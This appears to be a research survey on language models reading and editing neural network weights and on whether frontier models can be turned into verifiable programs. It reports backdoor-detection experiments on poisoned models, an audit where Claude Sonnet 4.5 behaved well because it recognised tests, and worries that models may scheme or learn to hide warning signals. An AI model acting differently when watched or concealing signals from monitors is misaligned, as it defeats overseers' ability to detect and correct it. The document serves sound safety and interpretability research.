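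There is a similar gap for factual knowledge. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to write models that answer four-option multiple-choice science questions, and let them choose the design. None chose a transformer. All three wrote plain sentences and compiled them into a sparse table with one row per sentence. On a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" gave the right option a support of 70, while the best rows for the other options gave 13 to 22.

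The best table answered 54.4% of questions correctly. A small transformer whose weights Opus 5.5 wrote got 36.1%, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned, got 82.1%. Deleting one line from a table changed about one answer out of 3,530, so a person can find and correct the source of a mistake. A program that replaced a whole model would be explicit in the same way, but Ok and Lee's tables contain what the writer knew and were not extracted from the network that scored 82.1%.

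### Reading networks that training produced

The four networks in the MIT experiment on naming games had learned to play by trial and error. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 could name all four games, in 12 of 12 attempts each. After the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depend on the weights.

However, the prompt had told the models what each input channel represents, such as the player, moving objects or rewards, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known kind of object on a known square. Sean Goedecke, one of the post's critics, showed that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a heatmap on which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

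To test whether Astra could read more than a layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where doing nothing whacks a mole | The nine holes and the name of the game | How the player whacks a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it | The moving hazards and the goal on the bottom row | That the ship fires the hazards |
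| A player on the middle row shoots up and down | The row, and in one of three runs the shooting | That missed shots wrap around the board |

Astra did read the weights here. When an early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, Astra identified exactly those six. But it misidentified the asteroid game as Frogger in all three runs. Auditing a network requires knowing what its actions do, which Astra mostly failed to determine.

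In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and their labels removed. With 90% confidence, the model recognised one network as trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It noticed that the output weights separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In CIFAR-10's usual order, those four classes are vehicles and the others are animals.

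Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles came at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was just as accurate, and Opus 5.5 found the new grouping. But it still named the classes by their usual positions:

| Output | Real class after the change | Class in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

The model interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. If it had followed the computation from pixels to outputs, the order wouldn't have mattered. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it misidentified the images as animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

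Opus 5.5 was much better at local calculations. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates, and the model inferred this from the stored variances. With the usual settings, each update keeps 90% of the old value, which starts at 1, so about 0.73 (0.9³) of the starting value remains after three updates. Ahmed describes the results as local arithmetic combined with familiar guesses about datasets. However, most conditions ran only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

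Kundu found the same division between structure and meaning even when the model could run Python. Opus 5.5 looked at the middle layers of three character-level language models, trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Its answer included the correct copying head in all 15 runs, but it named English as the training language every time. Network size also matters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

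So far, general-purpose models have recovered complete programs only from networks that language models wrote. They have recovered layouts, groups of outputs and single attention heads from trained networks. The specialised methods of Michaud and Huang and their colleagues produced programs from small trained networks, so training doesn't rule out a readable program. But those networks had learned tasks with short exact rules, and the researchers could check the programs against the networks' outputs. Researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of the task by asking the same two agents to decompile a trained Breakout network and measuring how closely their programs agree with it.

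### Looking for planted behaviour

An audit that detects tampering with a model could be useful even if it doesn't recover a full program. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights. In each pair, one model had learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to pick out the poisoned model by reading the files, without running code.

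Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were included throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers added them afterwards. Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time. In another test, Astra had to identify which of two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, was malicious. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time.

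Astra never found the keyword or described the malicious behaviour. In the easiest case, it detected that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models and mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish. In the harder case, it wrongly concluded that the poisoned model had learned to stop early.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters. They first trained this oracle to predict a network's output from its weights and an input. When it had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, it got stuck at 45% accuracy, which it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. When it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the other steps, it predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99% accuracy.

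They trained another version, without any backdoored networks, to answer questions about odd patterns in weights. On new networks, it scored a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time for one type of attack, and 81% for a mixture of four. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoors in the first test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical traces rather than the backdoor mechanism. Feeding in the weights one row at a time also becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

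### Repairing a language model

Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B attracted more attention than any other result. Before the edit, 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens because it kept repeating parts of its reasoning. The model scored 7.9%, and with so few finished answers it could hardly have scored much higher, however well it understood mathematics.

Astra ran the model on practice problems and traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. It removed this direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterwards, 33.1% of answers reached the limit and 48.1% were correct. The session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian magazine Инк.

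The gain therefore came mainly from letting the model finish. The MIT group tried the same on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, and the model's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that the group concluded such edits can remove an obstacle to an existing ability but may not create an ability the model lacks.

The successful edit is also weak evidence that Astra had found *the* cause of the loops. In Kundu's replication, Opus 5.5 raised the same Qwen model from 6.7% to 58.1% without touching that direction. It made the closing marker of the reasoning section more likely and the word "Wait" less likely, and it scaled down the final normalization. Scaling by a factor $s$ changes the output probabilities to

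$$\text{softmax}(s\,z)$$

where $z$ is the list of scores, and this has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature to $1/s$. Suppose the token that continues a loop leads its only rival by 4 points. It has a probability of 98.2%, but halving the scores lowers this to 88.1%, so the model is far more likely to leave the loop at each step. Scaling alone raised the score to about 21%. Curtis Pyke, another critic, had already found that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under different sampling settings.

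Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested such work more systematically, with 42 tasks. They measure every run of the network so that agents can't find an edit by unlimited trial and error. The score for a task is

$$S = G\,e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1u)\,(1-0.1c)$$

Here $G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, $D$ is the performance lost on other tasks, $u$ is the size of the edit, and $c$ is the share of the allowed runs that the agent used. A 10% loss on other tasks lowers the score by a fifth.

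| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The Claude models recognised impossible edits about as well as random guessing, and no agent repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient fitting did. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that the software flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them. Each model also had only one or two attempts per task.

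### Adding an ability the model lacks

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) avoided the limit seen in the Gemma experiment by adding new components instead of changing existing ones. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote extra attention heads and MLP neurons into two small language models. A gate multiplies the output of nearly every added group by exactly zero unless the input contains the right kind of problem.

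The agents could test multiplication only on numbers of up to six digits, but the official circuits solved every test problem with 13 to 20 digits in both models. A standard fine-tuning method with the same amount of practice material got at most 2.1% right on untested lengths. Adding circuits for six reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, from 20 to 41 points, above the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored 35. Scores on the other 18 tasks did not change.

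A manual gave the agents designs that had worked before for multiplication and two of the other tasks. For two more, evaluating logical expressions and following directions, it specified only what to compute, leaving the agents to design the circuit. In Qwen, 7 of 10 sessions on these two tasks produced a working circuit.

Perfect test scores don't guarantee exact programs here either. The addition circuits can fail when a carry has to pass through five to eight consecutive columns in which the two digits add up to 9. In random numbers, the chance of this is 1 in 10 for one column, and so about 1 in 100,000 for a run of five starting at a given place. A test with 100 problems per length will almost always miss such runs.

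Like the calculator that Sah compiled into Granite and Qwen, these circuits run alongside the learned model and don't explain its original weights.

### What is new about it

Much of the criticism is about the MIT post's claim that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal objects that the word covers very different setups, because only three of the experiments use raw weights alone and every experiment on a language model uses Python. Andreas Maier describes the written networks as hand-designed programs compiled into weights, which fits what Goworek and colleagues found. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* also reports that Salloum and Ali used the published logs to design an ordinary optimization method, which repaired a language model better than Astra had, in fewer runs.

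Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, called the post cool but suggested reading it as evidence that Astra is surprisingly good at traditional interpretability research. The way Astra found the copying heads in the small language models supports this reading. Astra multiplied their weight matrices together, a method from Elhage and colleagues that nobody had mentioned to it.

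Goworek and colleagues think the models can be useful without superhuman skill. Interpretability tools already produce far more output than people can read, and checking it is repetitive work that an agent using code could take over.

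## The dispute over extending extraction to frontier models

Long before the November 2026 experiments, researchers disagreed about whether any amount of interpretability work could turn a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into a program.

### Train, extract, verify

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that developers use neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, convert the results into ordinary code, and run only code that comes with a mathematical proof of its safety. They expect that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Their argument has four premises:

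1. Neural networks beat hand-written software because they are good at learning. Training can improve their weights in small steps, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide.
2. Once training ends, a network is only one way of running the algorithm it has found. Ordinary software could run the same algorithm as efficiently.
3. AI tools will be able to read the algorithm out of the weights and write it as code.
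4. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for the proof system Metamath takes 300 lines of Python, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

They conclude that people could keep the abilities that training discovers and also have a guarantee about the system they run.

The proposal depends most on the third premise. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark supported this premise with what he called a toy example, a program for addition. Like the program from Michaud and colleagues, it came from a trained network and had a proof of correctness.

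The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because it has to hold for code with enough structure to reason about. Writing a network's weights out as one enormous formula is not enough, since that formula is no easier to verify than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that structured code might run faster than a network, but their evidence comes from basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation.

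They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. Any true property of a computer with finitely many states has a proof, but that proof may amount to running every input. Gross and colleagues had to understand a tiny transformer in detail to find a much shorter proof.

### Is a large network too complex to extract?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the third premise for large models. They compare a large network to the weather because both have a huge number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind might take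 up a kilobyte. If that were enough, they argue, developers could have made the model orders of magnitude smaller. A shortened explanation also leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks are. They conclude that researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of individual mechanisms.

Both sides accept that if a compact program exists, the network is wasteful. Tegmark and Omohundro see this as a reason to expect efficient code, while Hendrycks and Hiscott see it as a reason to doubt that the program exists. Such waste can occur in small networks. Huang and colleagues reduced a four-layer transformer to three lines, although its only task was to find the most frequent letter.

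The best reply to the complexity argument is that no one person has to understand the whole program. Engineers build large software from functions they can check separately. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to split proofs in the same way. If finding a proof of length $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, two proofs of length 20 take about 2 million steps, while a single proof of length 40 takes about 1.1 trillion. Nobody would even have to read the program, as long as a trusted checker accepted the proof.

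This reply assumes that the network's computation divides into parts, which training doesn't guarantee. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so the arrangement of the parts may matter more than any single part. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model and found that even the choice of one pronoun involved 150 pieces.

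Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Christopher Potts defends the record in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He notes, for example, that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. His examples show that partial understanding is useful, but not whether anyone can extract a whole program.

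### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). This goal is weaker than Tegmark and Omohundro's, because understanding a network doesn't require replacing it. Gao argues that researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone what a model is doing, such as whether it is scheming against its developers. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may also fail without warning on future models. Since researchers can measure how complete their explanations are, he thinks the field can make steady progress and should keep trying.

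As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and they did not explain the MLPs. The sparse models from Gao's group perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because his group trained its models to have simple circuits, while GPT-2 was not trained that way. Gao next wants to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which might show how to build one at the level of GPT-2.

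He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible. One commenter on his post thinks it is impossible. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer, which takes nearly as much detail as understanding the whole model. Weaker evidence is also hard to get, since some networks compensate when researchers remove a component, and some heads work against the answer that other heads promote.

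Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had similar doubts and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal in late 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, that partial understanding already helps with safety, and that very capable AI may arrive soon. It concludes that most researchers should choose a safety problem and use the simplest method that solves it.

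The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal vectors, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple change worked better than more complex methods.

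The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. These networks re-express a model's internal vectors as features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on making the reconstructions more accurate, but found it hard to tell how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

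Gao replies that many pragmatic methods will break at some point, and nobody will know when. A commenter on his post adds that using a warning signal to correct a model encourages the model to hide the signal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability projects have to outperform methods that never look inside the model, the projects that survive will be those that do, whether or not they produce understanding.

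The two camps disagree more about how to spend limited time than about what is possible. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with enough investment. But the team's own successes don't bring researchers closer to extracting a program for a whole model, because a researcher can subtract a direction without knowing what algorithm uses it.

### Could AI systems do the work?

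If a shortage of skilled labour is holding extraction back, AI systems may be able to do the work. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to automate interpretability. A supporter of ambitious interpretability, commenting on Gao's post, considers a line of research promising if it could succeed after ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. The argument is that AI systems can do more of the skilled work every year and computers can check the results, so a task that would take people centuries may become feasible.

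The experiments of 2026 support part of this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each turned a Breakout network into exact Python in minutes, but a language model had written that network. These results don't show that AI labour can find a short program in a network that may not contain one.

Another concern, which Tegmark and Omohundro concede, is that an AI may have to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), matching human experts at any task, before it can convert all of its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think it would be too late to make AI safe by then. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI read the first one's weights, which may not require that level of ability.

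In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that even AGI might not be enough to prove claims about effects in the physical world. He agrees that AI will probably help people find proofs, but proofs about the physical world also need accurate models of physics, biology and people. Human experts have put millions of hours into such models, and Dickson sees no reason to expect human-level AI to finish them quickly.

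Testing whether an extracted program matches a network doesn't require a model of the world, because the program's outputs can be compared with the network's. AI agents can therefore get immediate feedback on the inputs they test, though a proof that the two match on all inputs also has to deal with the unstructured errors in trained weights. Dickson's objection applies when someone wants to prove that the extracted program is safe.

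Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. Similarly, a proof that a chatbot's code has no bugs wouldn't prove that its answers never mislead anyone.

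One commenter objects that Dickson evaluates the most extreme version of the proposal. Advocates of verification also have narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials or a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can specify these properties without simulating a human body. But they are properties of the equipment around an AI system, and guaranteeing them doesn't require extracting a program from the AI.

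### Tasks without a known rule

Most successful extractions involve tasks with short, exact rules, such as sorting or modular addition. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

Hinton's remark shows only that people didn't know a simple rule for recognising pedestrians, not that none exists. People also hadn't thought of adding numbers using waves of five frequencies until they found that method in a network. But modular addition has an exact definition, so the researchers could tell that the method was correct. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector might consist of thousands of weak clues with learned strengths. Engineers could test it against the network, but they couldn't formally verify that it gives the right answers because "pedestrian"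 has no exact definition.

Next-token prediction makes extraction even harder. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, researchers who try to start from a candidate algorithm struggle to write one for the whole task, and those who start by searching for a circuit may find that the entire model matters.

In that paper, Sun and Toneva try instead to relate the task to simpler ones. Their measure, congruity, compares the internal representations of two models, along with variants of each model that differ only in parts irrelevant to the task. A score near 1 means that the two models' methods can't be distinguished by these representations. Comparing next-token prediction in GPT-2 with identifying parts of speech gave a score of 0.48 across all tokens. The score was clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets, which depend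 heavily on grammar. The method may eventually divide language modelling into more manageable tasks, but it doesn't produce a program for any of them.

Studying smaller models could also reduce the work needed on large ones. Pythia language models of different sizes appear to use the same method to complete a sentence with the right name, so researchers could study the version with 160 million parameters instead of the one with 2.8 billion. This only helps with abilities the smaller model has.

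### Where the facts would go

A faithful program would also have to contain every fact that the model can recall. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training models on invented biographies. Each attribute was a random choice from a known list, so they could calculate how many bits of information it contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities:

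$$\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16\ \text{bits}$$

Birth city, university, major and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter once they had seen each fact 1,000 times, so each person's attributes took the equivalent of about 23 parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, citing an estimate of 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues (2025). The table applies several estimates to Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026 with 1.05 trillion parameters.

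| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | About 260 GB |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | About 130 GB |
| Seen 1,000 times, in a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token | About 1.5 | About 200 GB |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | About 90 GB |
| Estimate by Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | About 470 GB |

These figures estimate capacity, and nobody has measured how much the model knows, which could be far less. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. They also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB, which is under 1% of the 260 GB figure. Lu and colleagues (2024), whom *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*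 also cites, are less optimistic about what models can store, estimating that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

If the model did contain 260 GB of knowledge, no short program could reproduce it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 terabytes, so the program would be at least about an eighth of their size. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need over 300 years to read 260 GB of plain text.

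A large program could still be readable if it consisted of a fairly short algorithm and an enormous database. People could search the database and correct individual entries, as they can in Ok and Lee's tables of science facts. A model's knowledge might then be easier to check than it is now.

It is hard to separate the facts a model stores from the algorithm it runs. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that models store knowledge compactly across all their layers, and their models without MLPs still stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Researchers therefore couldn't copy the facts from any single component. Much of what a model learns, such as how formal a phrase sounds, also doesn't take the form of a name, an attribute and a value. Developers could have the extracted program look up facts elsewhere, but it would then no longer be a faithful copy of the model.

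### Several algorithms for one network

Even if a program and a network give the same output for every input, that doesn't prove the network works like the program. For example, two different programs can compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One program checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

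| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that looking inside the network may not reveal which program it uses, even though the programs use different intermediate values. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible set of neurons as the location of each intermediate value. They then swapped in values recorded on other inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used a candidate algorithm.

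They tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly in the same network, each in several places. They also found many subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, and more than one valid interpretation of a given subnetwork. XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers little evidence for choosing between explanations. With a larger task, researchers could rule out more candidates, but there would also be far more of them, too many to test.

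In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Several explanations could still fit equally well. Sun and Toneva's experiments suggest that better measurements can sometimes distinguish between them. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and created 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. In these experiments, Sun and Toneva knew the correct programs in advance.

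When more than one program matches a network, how much the choice between them matters depends on what the program is for. If two programs give the same output as the network on every possible input, either can replace it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict a network's behaviour or help people change it. But nobody can test a language model on every input. Two programs that agree on all the tests may give different answers to an unusual request, and an auditor who chose the wrong one would draw the wrong conclusion about how the model handles that request.

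### Replacing only some parts

These obstacles are less serious when extracting only selected parts of a model. Gao suggests that sparse circuits might explain a small slice of an existing model, for instance by connecting a sparse model to it on one narrow kind of text. Huang and colleagues think language models may contain short sub-programs for algorithmic tasks. If engineers can extract these parts, check each one and run it as code, less of the model remains unexplained.

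Replacing part of a model with explicit code may not reduce risk in proportion to the amount replaced. The parts that are easiest to extract perform tasks with exact rules, for which engineers can already write software. The remaining neural network would still hold most of the factual knowledge, interpret ambiguous requests, and control when each extracted program runs. Any computation behind scheming would probably remain there too.

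The remainder can also misuse code that works perfectly, as Granite did when it added stray digits to the correct output of Sah's calculator.

Extracting more parts may not explain the whole model, either. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might find an explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. To build a program from such pieces, engineers would need a rule for choosing the right piece for each input. If a neural network made that choice, the program's behaviour would still depend on a component nobody had explained.

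Leaving part of a system neural may not matter for improving one skill or finding the cause of a particular error, but it does matter for a guarantee about the whole system, unless explicit code controls what the neural part is allowed to do. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal includes such a control. Secure hardware would carry out an AI's proposed action only if the AI supplied a valid proof that the action follows the rules. This would block rule-breaking actions even if nobody understood the AI's internal reasoning, so it doesn't require extraction. It works only where people can state the rules precisely, which is possible for access to a computer but much harder for manipulation in conversation.

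Developers could avoid the remainder entirely by using only verified software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker welcomed using AI to write verified tools but thought that replacing generally capable AI with those tools would be uncompetitive. A company that made this replacement would have to give up every ability that nobody had managed to turn into code.
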